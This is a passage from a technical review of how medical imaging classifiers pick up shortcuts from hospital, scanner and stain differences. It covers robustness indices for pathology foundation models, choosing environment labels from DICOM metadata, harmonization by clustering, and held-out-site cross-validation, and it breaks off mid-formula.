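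Study labels are an imperfect substitute for site labels, though, because one study can span many sites, and ADNI alone covered 62. The 17 studies also recruited very different people, from nine-year-olds to pensioners. A classifier using only age and sex reached 37.9% accuracy, so part of the image-based classifier's 71.5% surely reflects who took part. The image-based classifier also tended to confuse studies of young people with one another. It could still separate the two rounds of an autism project whose participants were of similar ages, which age alone doesn't explain. Glocker and colleagues provide cleaner evidence for a scanner effect because they matched their groups, although only on age and sex.

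### Was a Parkinson's classifier partly a site classifier?

In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023) used 1,880 brain scans that 41 sites had contributed to Parkinson's disease research. A network trained to identify the site was right 85% of the time, and evening out the image intensities did not change that. Given only maps of how each brain had to deform to fit a template, it was still right 54% of the time.

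In a follow-up, *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, Souza, Winder and colleagues started with a classifier that separated 867 patients from 1,013 healthy people with 74% accuracy. They froze the network except for its last layer, which they replaced with one trained to predict scanner model, site or sex. The new layer could only draw a straight boundary through the existing features, not build new ones. It identified the scanner model (out of 19) with 79% accuracy, the site (out of 41) with 71% and the patient's sex with 75%. The figure for sex is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing "male" every time would have been right for 65% of the test scans.

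So the diagnostic features contained information about the site. To estimate whether the predicted diagnosis depended on that information, Souza and colleagues used a mediation analysis, which splits the association between the true and predicted diagnosis into a direct part and an indirect part that runs through the inferred site. The two parts were about equal (1.49 direct and 1.50 indirect). For the scanner, the indirect part was smaller (2.00 direct and 0.73 indirect). They left sex out of this analysis because Parkinson's was about equally common among the men and women in the data, so sex was not a useful shortcut.

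This analysis probably overstates the case. Site and disease were linked in the data, and one source, OASIS, contributed only healthy people, so even a classifier that detected only Parkinson's would have features that predict the site to some degree. The site and diagnosis predictions also come from the same features, so some association between them is expected. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (2026) reports that the site can be decoded from brain MRI networks before any training, so high site accuracy does not show that the network learned the site to help with diagnosis.

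Matthias Wilms, who worked on both studies, gave further evidence in a talk described in University of Michigan MIDAS's *Parkinson's Classification and the Hidden Traps of Multi-Site Data*. When the team tested the classifier on a site left out of training, its accuracy dropped suddenly. Before that, clinicians had looked at maps of the brain regions that most influenced the classifier, recognised the regions that Parkinson's affects, and said they trusted the system. The classifier probably relied partly on differences between sites, but the drop could also come from the kind of scanner mismatch that Glocker and colleagues saw in their last two rows.

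### Tissue slides

Laboratories stain most tissue slides with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns the rest pink. Tissue takes up these dyes differently depending on how long the laboratory fixes it. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* also lists reagent concentrations and differences between staining batches as sources of variation, and notes that slides vary within a laboratory as well as between laboratories. Scanning and compression alter the image further.

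The public PLISM dataset makes it possible to compare stain and scanner because it contains 46 human tissue types, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven machines, with every location aligned across all 91 combinations. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used it to test seven pathology foundation models. These models are pretrained on many images and reused as feature extractors. They turn each image tile into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and tiles with similar embeddings count as neighbours.

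The models had to find a tile's counterpart from another scanner or stain among 256 candidates. They picked the right tile 75% to 98% of the time when only the scanner differed, and 56% to 83% of the time when only the stain differed. Stain therefore seems to disrupt matching more than scanner does, although part of the gap arises because each stain needed its own section of tissue, and neighbouring sections do not contain exactly the same cells.

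In real hospital data, a model's embeddings can group tissue tiles by scanner. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026) clustered the Phikon-v2 model's embeddings of lymph-node tiles from five Dutch medical centres. The clusters agreed moderately with the centre (0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and not at all with whether the tile contained cancer (0.00). Three of the centres used the same scanner model, and their tiles formed a single cloud. The other two each used a different scanner, and their tiles formed separate clouds, so the "centre" label in this collection is largely a scanner label.

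### Counting neighbours: the robustness index

Each site code in the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection in which Howard and colleagues had already documented site signatures, stands for one institution and one cancer type, so the code identifies the cancer type. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) avoided this problem in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* by choosing five centres that had each contributed several cancer types. They took 2,000 tiles covering five cancer types and examined which ones ten foundation models place close together.

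Their measure, the robustness index, now exists in two forms. Both start by finding the k nearest neighbours of each tile and sorting them by whether they share its tissue class and its centre. Suppose a breast-cancer tile from hospital A has these ten neighbours:

| Neighbour | Count |
|---|---|
| Breast cancer, hospital A (same class, same centre: SS) | 4 |
| Breast cancer, another hospital (same class, other centre: SO) | 2 |
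| Another cancer, hospital A (other class, same centre: OS) | 3 |
| Another cancer, another hospital (other class, other centre: OO) | 1 |

The original index of de Jong and colleagues divides the number of neighbours from the same class by the number from the same centre:

R = (SS + SO) / (SS + OS) = (4 + 2) / (4 + 3) = 0.86.

A value above 1 means that tissue class shapes the neighbourhood more than the centre does. The later form leaves out the neighbours that match on both counts or on neither, since they can't show which of the two brought the tiles together:

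RI = SO / (SO + OS) = 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.40.

RI runs from 0 to 1, with break-even at 0.5. For a whole dataset, both forms add up the counts over all tiles before dividing. Given the same neighbours, they always agree on which side of break-even a model falls, because R is above 1 and RI is above 0.5 exactly when SO is larger than OS. But R, the original form, can make a model look better balanced than it is. If the tile had 44 SS neighbours instead of 4, R would rise to 46/47, or 0.98, while RI would stay at 0.40.

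De Jong and colleagues used the original form with k = 50. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Virchow and UNI2-h scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74. A simple classifier on the embeddings usually predicted the centre more accurately than the cancer. For Phikon-v2, it predicted the centre correctly for 99.3% of tiles and the cancer for 83%.

They then traced each mistake to the tiles that caused it, which is possible because a nearest-neighbour classifier gives a tile the most common class among its neighbours. They used only breast and colon cancer, because all five centres had contributed both. If the centre did not matter, about one in five of the misleading tiles should come from the same centre as the misclassified one. Every model exceeded that, and for Phikon-v2 the share among the closest misleading tiles was over 95%. The misleading tiles show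 a different cancer and so come from different slides, which means that similarity between tiles from the same slide can't explain the result. This is good evidence that the centre causes errors in nearest-neighbour classification. A classifier that learns which features to ignore might make fewer of them.

### Twenty models on one benchmark

In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) built PathoROB, a benchmark based on the later form of the index, with 28 tissue classes from 34 medical centres. All 20 models they tested had deficits, with scores from 0.463 to 0.877, according to a summary by Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*. Models with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.692). Kömen and colleagues also combined stain normalization, which shifts an image's colours towards a reference, with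 batch correction, which adjusts the embeddings to reduce differences between centres. This made errors considerably less likely, but performance still dropped across centres.

A low index matters mainly if classifiers built on the embeddings use the centre. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, tested this on 20 models with a procedure from PathoROB that resembles the five cohorts of Zech and colleagues. They trained simple classifiers on the embeddings and strengthened the link between centre and tissue class in the training data in steps from none to complete, keeping the number of tiles and the overall share of each class and centre fixed. The test tiles came from the same centres but had no such link. Models with a higher index lost less accuracy as the link strengthened, with a rank correlation between 0.86 and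 0.92 on each of three datasets. The index is therefore a fairly good guide to how strongly a classifier will use the centre when centre and class are linked in the training data.

It also has a weakness, which Grisi and colleagues found in the benchmark's lymph-node dataset, Camelyon. A tile counts towards the index only if at least one of its nearest neighbours is of the SO or OS kind. On Camelyon, most tiles have only SS neighbours nearby, so between 10% and 46% of tiles count, and which ones do depends on the model. Their alternative searches outward from every tile until it has found five neighbours of each kind. With d_SO and d_OS as the average distances to them, the score for the tile is

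(d_OS − d_SO) / (d_OS + d_SO),

which is positive when tissue class outweighs the centre. It ranks the models almost as the index does (a correlation of 0.95), but it also shows how the tiles differ within each model. For Virchow2, one of the two best on the typical Camelyon tile, 13% of tiles did not have a positive score. For the worst, Hibou-L, it was 99%.

PANDA-PLUS-Bench, Ebbert and Della Corte's own benchmark, shows that individual slides also have a signature. Its nine prostate biopsies come from nine patients at one Dutch hospital. Embeddings from seven foundation models were enough to identify the slide for 81% to 90% of tiles, compared with 11% by chance. Classifiers that graded the tissue were right for 72% to 80% of tiles when trained on other tiles from the same slide, but for only 47% to 60% on a slide they had not seen. Because each slide comes from a different patient, its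 signature mixes staining with the patient's own biology. The model with the strongest slide signature, HistoEncoder, also did best on unseen slides, so a strong signature does not always mean poor transfer. Nine slides are too few to rank the models, however.

### Have larger pretraining sets reduced the problem?

The correlation of 0.692 suggests that they have. Filiot and colleagues attribute the better robustness of recent models to the scale and diversity of their training data. Developers have also begun to publish their models' scores. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin AI institute, the developers of GenBio-PathFM, a 2026 model, report PathoROB results alongside accuracy. For eight models, the table shows the number of pretraining slides listed by Grisi and colleagues and the index measured by Filiot and colleagues.

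| Model | Pretraining slides | Index on Camelyon | Average index on three datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 500,000 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| UNI2-h | over 350,000 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| GenBio-PathFM | about 177,000 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,000 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Phikon-v2 | about 58,000 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Phikon | 6,000 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

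The best score belongs to GenBio-PathFM, which had about 6% as many slides as Virchow2. Midnight-12k matches UNI2-h with roughly a thirtieth of the slides. It had an advantage, since it trained on the Cancer Genome Atlas, which supplies one of the three test sets, but the two are also close on Camelyon. Being new is no guarantee either: OpenMidnight 1.1, one of the seven models in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias*, averages 0.60. (Fine-tuning on matched images raises most of these models to around 0.9.)

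Comparing successive versions of the same model is fairer, because more of the training setup stays the same. In the measurements by Grisi and colleagues, UNI scored 0.11 on Camelyon, while UNI2-h, trained on over three times as many slides, scored 0.52. Virchow2 used twice as many slides as Virchow and scored 0.81 rather than 0.75, but its developers had also adapted the image augmentation to pathology. H-optimus-1 used at least twice as many slides as H-optimus-0 and scored practically the same, 0.66. Phikon-v2 used nearly ten times as many as Phikon, and both scored close to zero. Hibou-L, trained on more than a million slides, scored 0.01. Across all 20 models, the rank correlation between the number of slides and the Camelyon score works out at about 0.4, which is too weak to rule out chance with so few models.

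Grisi and colleagues included a model pretrained on ordinary photographs as a control. It scored 0.56 on Camelyon, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models. It was also the worst at telling tumour from normal tissue, so it isn't a better choice, but the result suggests that pretraining on slides can strengthen the site signature. Their explanation is that such pretraining rewards a network for capturing any structure that recurs in the images, and a laboratory's colours recur as reliably as its tumours. Adding more slides from the same few laboratories would not change that. Variety of sources can't be the whole answer either, because Virchow2's 3.1 million slides all came from the archive of one New York cancer centre.

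Size has probably helped somewhat, but how a model is trained seems to matter at least as much. GenBio-PathFM adds a second stage to the usual training method, but it differs from the other models in so many ways that its results can't be credited to that stage alone.

Experiments that deliberately vary the stain or scanner also give mixed results. In the soft-tissue tumour study by Chai and colleagues, UNI2, Virchow and TITAN held up well, especially when the training set included a few slides with other stains. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) found that scanner bias persists in foundation models, and tested a remedy on predicting a lung-cancer mutation. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias* cites another experiment, in which different machines scanned the same slides. The AUC hardly changed, but the predicted probabilities shifted with the scanner,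 which could put the same patient on either side of a treatment threshold. Neither model size nor the scale of pretraining reliably predicted how robust a model would be.

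## Which piece of metadata should define an environment, and how reliable is it?

A good environment label separates images for which the suspected shortcut behaves differently, and leaves enough sick and healthy patients in each group to detect the difference. The hospital is the obvious choice, but it is often too broad or too small a group. Grouping by hospital can hide a shortcut that differs between scanners at the same site, and a hospital that contributed only five scans has too few to compare with anything. The best metadata field varies between datasets, and its values may be wrong or missing.

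### What each level separates

| Environment label | Differences it separates | Differences that remain inside each group |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Populations, referral systems, screening programmes | Hospitals, machines and settings |
| Hospital | Patient mix, staff habits, labelling practice | Departments and machines |
| Department | How ill the patients are, portable or fixed machines | Individual machines, changes over time |
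| Manufacturer | Broad types of detector and image processing | Models, settings and patient mix |
| Scanner model | Hardware | Software, settings and patient mix |
| Individual machine | Calibration, location, the patients it serves | Protocols, upgrades and repairs |
| Software version | Reconstruction and processing methods | Settings that staff choose |
| Protocol | Sequence, view, dose or stain | Machines and patient mix |
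| Time period | Upgrades, epidemics, changes in labelling | Machines and hospitals within the same period |

These levels cannot be put in a single order from coarse to fine. Grouping by scanner model, for example, puts machines from different hospitals together, and those hospitals may use them very differently. *AutoComBat* (Carré, Battistella and colleagues, 2022) examined a public collection of brain-tumour MRI scans from eight centres. On the GE Signa Excite scanner model, the average repetition time (the interval between successive radio pulses, which strongly affects contrast) was 2,989 milliseconds at Henry Ford Hospital in Detroit and 45 milliseconds at St Joseph Hospital in Phoenix.

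Grouping by hospital can combine scans from different scanner models into one environment. Henry Ford's 98 contrast-enhanced scans came from at least seven models. One model produced 31 scans, another produced 15, and three produced one each, while 38 scans had no model recorded.

In the survey by Mackenzie and colleagues, test images from one mammography machine differed after five months, but its machine label would have stayed the same. The software version might also stay the same after such a change, because staff can change a setting without installing new software.

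### One hospital, two machines

In an invented example, a hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays on two machines. One serves intensive care, where 80% of patients have pneumonia, and the other serves a clinic, where 10% do. Grain appears in 90% of the intensive-care machine's images and 10% of the clinic machine's. On each machine, grain is unrelated to pneumonia. A lung opacity appears in 70% of the patients with pneumonia and 30% of the others.

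| Patients with pneumonia among images that have | Intensive-care machine | Clinic machine | Whole hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| grain | 288 of 360 (80%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 294 of 420 (70%) |
| no grain | 32 of 40 (80%) | 54 of 540 (10%) | 86 of 580 (15%) |
| a lung opacity | 224 of 248 (90%) | 42 of 204 (21%) | 266 of 452 (59%) |
| no lung opacity | 96 of 152 (63%) | 18 of 396 (5%) | 114 of 548 (21%) |

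In the hospital-wide column, grain looks like a better sign of pneumonia than the opacity. Separating the images by machine exposes this shortcut, because on either machine grain makes no difference to the chance of pneumonia, while an opacity still raises it. Adding a second hospital wouldn't expose it if that hospital also used a machine that produces grainy images in intensive care.

Defining environments by machine doesn't remove differences in how common the disease is. An opacity means a 90% chance of pneumonia in intensive care but only 21% in the clinic, where the disease is much rarer. A training method that required the same percentage in every environment would reject the opacity along with the image grain. The developer has to compare patients scanned on the same machine or correct for how common the disease is.

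The arrangement is realistic. In the study by Zech and colleagues, Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used different makes of machine and had different pneumonia rates.

### The view as a finer label

Chest X-rays give a reason to use labels finer than the hospital. Networks can infer a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists cannot do. Lotter (2024) found that acquisition parameters influence these predictions, and that mitigating their effect reduces underdiagnosis bias, in which a classifier misses disease more often in some groups of patients than in others. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite this work as evidence that the view is a major contributor. *RadDiff* (2026) attributes this bias to acquisition factors that make some groups' images look less abnormal, so a model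 overlooks disease in them.

If one group of patients had front-to-back images more often, a classifier could use the view as a clue to both the group and the illness. Defining environments by both hospital and view could reveal this shortcut, which could go undetected if all the views from a hospital were grouped into one environment.

In response to Lotter's findings, Sutariya and Petersen kept only frontal images. Their disease classifier's features still predicted race somewhat, with an AUC of 0.64 on the collection used for training and 0.62 on another. The frontal images included both front-to-back and back-to-front views, so an unknown share of this signal may still come from the view.

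### How fine is too fine?

Published site labels can be coarse. ABIDE I, a public collection of brain scans for autism research, has 1,112 scans under 17 site labels. Islam, García Cuenco and colleagues (2026) used it to audit site probes in *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score*. They report that the labels for UM, UCLA and Leuven each merge two sub-samples that ABIDE had released separately. Eleven of the 17 sites also mix scans with different voxel sizes (the dimensions of the smallest block in the image) or different matrices (the number of rows and columns).

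So resolution varies within most ABIDE sites, even though a developer would treat each site as a single environment. If a site had scanned more of its autistic participants at the finer resolution, a classifier could use resolution as a shortcut there. Islam and colleagues did not examine whether any site did so. Splitting the three merged labels would make the groups only slightly smaller, giving 20 groups with an average of 56 scans instead of 17 with an average of 65. Splitting every site by voxel size and matrix as well could leave some very small groups.

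A Parkinson's dataset shows the problem with fine-grained environment labels. *HarmonyTM* (Souza, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) used 1,817 brain scans from 83 centres. Forty-three centres contributed fewer than ten scans each, and 21 of those contributed fewer than five. According to the paper's list of contributions, 44 centres supplied scans only of healthy people and nine supplied scans only of patients. Comparing scans within any one of those 53 centres cannot show whether a cue is related to Parkinson's.

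Souza and colleagues used scanner type as their label instead, which gave 23 groups. This merges small centres with larger ones and more often puts patients and healthy people in the same group. But it can bring a shortcut back. Many of the centres with only healthy people belonged to ADNI, the Alzheimer's project, and several used the same Siemens model as centres in a Parkinson's project. Within that scanner group, a model could then use any other difference between the two projects' scans to predict the diagnosis.

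The number of possible groups grows very quickly when the label includes protocol settings. In *Metadata Supervised Imaging Representations for Modelling and Controlling Acquisition Variability*, Avci, Borges and colleagues (2026) found 21,660 combinations of settings in 169,634 brain scans from two London hospital trusts, or about eight scans per combination. They sorted the numerical settings into ranges, which reduced the number of combinations to 1,415 and raised the average to about 120 scans. This is a sensible compromise because a tiny difference in timing should hardly change the image, but it doesn't guarantee that each group contains both diagnoses.

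### Errors and gaps in the header

Staff usually start a scan by choosing a preset protocol, and the machine copies information from the preset into the DICOM header. Gueld, Kohnen and colleagues (2002) found that this causes errors in the field for the examined body part, because staff often used a preset meant for another body part to get a better picture and did not correct the field afterwards. In a repeat check of 562 images, the error rate was 15.3%. *Large-Scale Integration of DICOM Metadata into HL7-FHIR for Medical Research* describes the same cause more than two decades later.

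These errors are unlikely to be random, since staff presumably choose an unusual preset for particular kinds of patient. Selby and colleagues found that another field, the series description, gave the view for only 56.5% of 22,274 chest radiographs. Where it did give one, relying on it would have meant labeling a side view as frontal in 2.9% of cases.

The hospital's name is rarely missing but often inconsistent. McEnery and Tannir (2014), in *DICOM Imaging Metadata*, checked 34,829 CT studies from other institutions. About 99% had an institution name, but only 35% had both a name and an address. Those with both contained 2,977 different combinations, many of them redundant because one machine stored a street address and another only the city and state.

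In *A large dataset of brain imaging linked to health systems data*, Camilleri, Gouzou and colleagues (2026) found similar variation in Scottish brain scans from 2010 to 2018. The MRI scans had 722 distinct institution names, some of which were spelling variants of the same name. The protocol field had 185,591 distinct values across 3.37 million MRI series, and the body-part field was empty for 54% of the series. Using the raw institution names as labels would split one hospital into several false environments. The same could happen with manufacturer names if some machines abbreviate them.

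Even a modest error rate can undermine a good label. Suppose that 15% of the images in the two-machine example, chosen at random, have the wrong machine recorded. Among the images labelled "intensive care", 78% of the grainy ones would then come from patients with pneumonia, compared with 31% of the others. Among those labelled "clinic", the figures would be 46% and 11%. Grain would appear to predict pneumonia on both machines, although it does so on neither. The cause is that most of the clinic images that end up in the intensive-care group have no grain and show healthy patients. (The 15% is borrowed from the body-part field. The error rate for machine names may be much lower.)

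Some labels disappear before a developer receives the data. Avci and colleagues worked with scans after software had removed 151 header fields that might identify a patient. In Scotland, Camilleri and colleagues needed approval for each header field they wanted to use. *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning*, a white paper from a 2016 meeting, warns that de-identification can remove metadata that later processing requires. Converting images to JPEG or PNG also discards the DICOM header unless someone saves its contents separately.

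Published descriptions of a dataset can supply only some of the missing metadata. *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging* found that 85% of public eye-imaging datasets named the device and its manufacturer and 86% the country, but only 19% gave the period of collection. Without that period, it would be difficult to define environments by time or tell whether a scanner was upgraded during collection.

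### Recovering labels from the images

Developers can sometimes work out a missing field from others. *Public data homogenization for AI model development in breast cancer* recommends using technical settings that survived anonymization, such as the flip angle, to identify the type of MRI scan. When the header doesn't help, developers may be able to recover fields from the image itself. Avci and colleagues trained a network to match each brain scan with a description of its settings, then used simple classifiers on the network's features to recover individual fields. Their 3D version identified the imaging plane almost perfectly but estimated timing less accurately, with average errors of about 11 milliseconds for echo time and 855 milliseconds for repetition time.

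The same network can flag headers that do not fit their images. Avci and colleagues corrupted the metadata of half their test scans, then used the mismatch between image and header to separate corrupted records from clean ones. The AUC was 0.98 for large errors and nearly 1 for large deletions. Subtle errors and deletions were harder to detect, which is a significant limitation for environment labels because confusing two similar scanners would probably be a subtle error. The mistakes were also artificial, so the results may not apply to those staff make.

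### Grouping scans without a site label

A developer can let an algorithm group the scans instead of recovering the true label. ComBat, a harmonization method, adjusts the mean and spread of image measurements in each batch of scans, but it must be given the batches in advance. AutoComBat, developed by Carré and colleagues, finds them by clustering similar scans, with at least five per cluster. It can use 15 header fields, 15 measurements of image quality such as noise and contrast, or both.

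Carré and colleagues tested it on 232 patients with brain tumours. They took 91 measurements of brightness and texture from normal white matter, which should look much the same in everyone, and counted how many varied significantly less between patients after correction. FLAIR, in the last column, is a type of MRI that suppresses the signal from fluid.

| Correction | Contrast-enhanced T1 scans | FLAIR scans |
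|---|---|---|
| ComBat, batches = centres | 68% | 79% |
| AutoComBat, header fields | 62% | 60% |
| AutoComBat, image quality | 75% | 8% |
| AutoComBat, both | 54% | 52% |
| Standard image preprocessing, no batches | 82% | 78% |

Clustering by image quality gave the best batches for one type of scan and almost useless ones for the other. Combining all the available information did not help. On the FLAIR scans, the combination did best on the validation data but lost that advantage on the test data, so a developer could not have relied on validation to choose the grouping. Ordinary preprocessing, which needs no labels, did as well as or better than every version of AutoComBat.

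Results for telling high-grade from low-grade tumours were also mixed. With all the measurements from FLAIR scans, the median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two tumour types) was 0.77 for AutoComBat with both kinds of information, 0.76 with header fields alone and 0.75 for ComBat by centre. With only 58 test patients, these differences are too small to show which method is better. With brightness measurements alone, clustering by image quality lowered the median balanced accuracy from 0.71 without correction to 0.61.

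Clusters can also reflect differences in disease. In *Performance comparison of modified ComBat for harmonization of radiomic features*, Da-Ano and colleagues (2020) clustered patients by measurements of their tumours. For 119 patients with cervical cancer, treated at three centres that each used consistent settings, the clusters matched the centres for all but one patient. Another 98 patients, with cancer of the larynx, came from five centres whose settings varied so much that labelling the batches by hand would have required more than 15 labels. Clustering divided these patients into two batches, of 38 and 60.

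Carré and colleagues object that clusters based on the tumour may reflect the outcome a model is meant to predict. Correcting for them could then remove real signs of disease. Da-Ano and colleagues had checked for this and found that 16% of patients in one cluster and 15% in the other did not respond to treatment. These shares are close, but the clusters could still differ in tumour size or stage. *MRI-based radiomics for predicting histology in malignant salivary gland tumors* reduces the risk by clustering on acquisition parameters instead. Another option is to correct for more than one label. In *Generalized ComBat harmonization methods for radiomic features*, Horng, Singh and colleagues (2022) developed versions of ComBat for multiple batch effects.

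### Learning the groups, and the limits of doing so

Better clustering can't fully replace metadata. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, proved that the inputs and labels alone can't identify which features are stable across environments, unless the developer adds an assumption. Their example uses coloured digits. In the pooled data, a digit's shape agrees with its label 75% of the time and its colour 85% of the time. There are at least two ways this could arise from two equally large environments:

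- Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in both, while colour agrees 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Shape is the stable cue.
- Colour agrees 85% of the time in both, while shape agrees 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Colour is the stable cue.

The pooled data are identical in the two cases, so no algorithm can determine from them which cue is stable. Lin and colleagues tested this with EIIL, a method that infers environments from the behaviour of an ordinarily trained model. It reached 67.2% accuracy on new data when shape was the stable cue but only 17.8% when colour was. Invariant risk minimization with the true environment labels reached 66.4% and 84.7%, respectively.

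Their own method, ZIN, forms the groups from additional metadata such as time or location. For each group k, it compares the error R of a shared classifier with that of a classifier fitted to the group alone, and adds up the differences:

penalty = Σₖ [Rₖ(shared) − Rₖ(own)].

One part of the system assigns cases to groups so as to make this penalty as large as possible. Another part learns features that keep both the penalty and the overall error small. If a cue works differently in different groups, each group's own classifier can use it better than the shared one can, so relying on that cue increases the penalty. In the ZIN paper's experiments, the method performed about as well as invariant risk minimization with the true environment labels. ZIN works only if the metadata captures how the shortcut varies, so a header stripped of all scanner information would help little against a scanner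 shortcut.

In ZIN, the developer still has to choose the number of groups. Hu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hierarchy-Grounded Domains with Adaptive Granularity for Clinical Domain Generalization*, tried to learn how fine the groups should be from health records rather than images. They argue that treating each patient as an environment is too fine and makes training unstable, while grouping by institution and admission year is too broad. Their method starts from a standard tree of diagnoses and decides, branch by branch, whether to merge related conditions. Its area under the precision-recall curve was up to 12.8% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best competing method. An imaging version could use a tree of manufacturers, models and machines, but it would still depend on those fields being recorded correctly.

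## Does testing on held-out sites reveal the shortcut?

Testing a classifier only at hospitals absent from its training data usually exposes a shortcut based on the site, because recognising a hospital no longer improves its accuracy. But performance can also drop at a new hospital for other reasons, and this test can't detect a shortcut that works at every hospital.

### Splitting at random and splitting by site

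A hypothetical dataset contains 300 tumour slides, one per patient, from five hospitals. The task is to predict from each slide whether the tumour has a certain mutation.

| Hospital | With the mutation | Without it | Share with the mutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| B | 10 | 50 | 17% |
| C | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| D | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| E | 20 | 60 | 25% |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 33% |

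Suppose a classifier only recognises which hospital a slide came from and scores each slide with that hospital's mutation rate. After a random split, the training and test sets contain the same hospitals with similar rates, so this classifier has an AUC of about 0.70. If the developer instead trains on hospitals B, C, D and E and tests on A, the classifier has no rate for A. It may score A's slides high or low, depending on which hospital's slides they resemble, but it gives them all roughly the same score, so the AUC is about 0.5.

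This works because all the test slides come from one hospital. If the test set pools slides from several unseen hospitals, the classifier can still score slides from one hospital higher than slides from another, which may raise or lower the AUC. It is safer to calculate the AUC separately for each held-out hospital.

In cross-validation, a developer divides the data into parts called folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until every fold has been the test set. Grouped cross-validation keeps all the data from a site in the same fold, and leave-one-site-out testing uses one site per fold. Each round trains a new model, so the result measures how well the training method works on new sites. External validation tests one finished model on data from outside the collection, which can also expose cues that the whole collection shares.

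Developers choose when to stop training, which settings to use and where to put the cut-off by trying versions of the model on validation data. Those data must also come from outside the test hospital, or the result no longer describes performance at an unseen hospital. In *With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination*, Vanchhay, Hussain and colleagues (2026) classified 5,036 stomach slides from five Korean hospitals, testing on each hospital in turn and taking validation slides only from the four training hospitals. Changing one setting raised the AUC on the held-out hospitals by 0.016, but they did not adopt the change because choosing it from those results would have meant tuning on the test data.

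The validation slides came from the same hospitals as the training slides, so a version of the model that relied on site signatures could have scored best in validation and been selected. Reserving another hospital for validation would prevent this, but would leave only three for training.

### What happened when the sites were kept apart

The fullest comparison of the two kinds of split is in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021). It used Cancer Genome Atlas slides from over 3,000 patients with six cancers: breast, colorectal, kidney, head and neck, and two types of lung cancer.

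They first trained networks to name the site that had submitted each slide. The average AUC for telling one site from the rest ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for kidney cancer. Patients also differed between sites, including in tumour stage for all six cancers. But a network that used only clinical facts about the patient and tumour identified the site with an average AUC of 0.623. Most of what distinguishes the sites therefore seems to come from how each one prepared and scanned its slides.

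Stain normalization did not remove the signature. The average AUC for identifying the site stayed above 0.85 with every method and every cancer, even when Howard and colleagues converted the slides to greyscale. Normalization made some colour measurements more alike but had little effect on differences in fine texture.

They then trained networks to predict 58 clinical, genetic and demographic features, using three folds each time. In the standard version, they balanced the folds for the feature and ignored the site. In the other version, which they call preserved-site cross-validation, they kept each site within one fold. Both versions normally trained on about two-thirds of the patients, so the amount of data should not explain much of the difference in results.

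Keeping the sites apart lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average, with changes ranging from a gain of 0.042 to a fall of 0.291. Of the 56 features that the networks could predict with standard folds, 51 had a lower AUC with sites kept apart, and predictions for 20 were no longer distinguishable from chance. The table shows some of the larger falls.

| Feature | Cancer | Standard folds | Sites kept apart |
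|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Lung, squamous | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Three years without progression | Lung, squamous | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| *RHOA* mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *ALK* fusion | Lung, squamous | 0.678 | 0.404 |

The AUC fell much less for features that pathologists routinely assess. It did not differ for tumour grade in head and neck cancer or for HER2, a protein used to guide treatment, in breast cancer. It fell only slightly for grade in kidney cancer and for oestrogen-receptor status in breast cancer.

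Unfamiliar stains and scanners can also lower the AUC, as Glocker and colleagues saw with brain scans. But the grade classifiers in the Cancer Genome Atlas were also tested on unfamiliar slides, and their performance barely fell. So unfamiliarity alone is unlikely to explain why ancestry prediction in breast cancer fell to chance, although it might disrupt a faint signal more than an obvious one.

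The University of Chicago allowed a more direct check because it was the only site where most of the breast-cancer patients had African ancestry. A classifier could therefore learn to associate its slides with that ancestry. Classifiers trained with standard folds made significantly more false predictions of African ancestry there than classifiers trained with folds that kept sites separate. This fits a site shortcut well, but the test included only 20 patients, three of them of European ancestry.

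An AUC of 0.404 means the classifier tended to rank positive cases below negative ones. A site cue could cause this if its correlation with the label reversed at the held-out sites. Chance could also cause it, since Howard and colleagues note that some of the genetic changes were rare.

Some evidence suggests that testing on sites not used for training predicts which features a classifier can detect in external data. In colorectal cancer, classifiers for *BRAF* mutations and for microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair, had already worked on external patients. Both features also remained detectable when training and test sites were kept separate.

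### Balancing the folds

Assigning whole sites to folds at random can put most patients with a rare mutation in one fold. Howard and colleagues avoid this where they can by using quadratic programming, an optimization method, to assign the sites.

Let n_sf be the number of patients from site s in outcome class f, and N_f the total in that class across all sites. Let m_sc be 1 if site s goes into fold c and 0 if it does not. With k folds, the program chooses the values of m_sc that minimize

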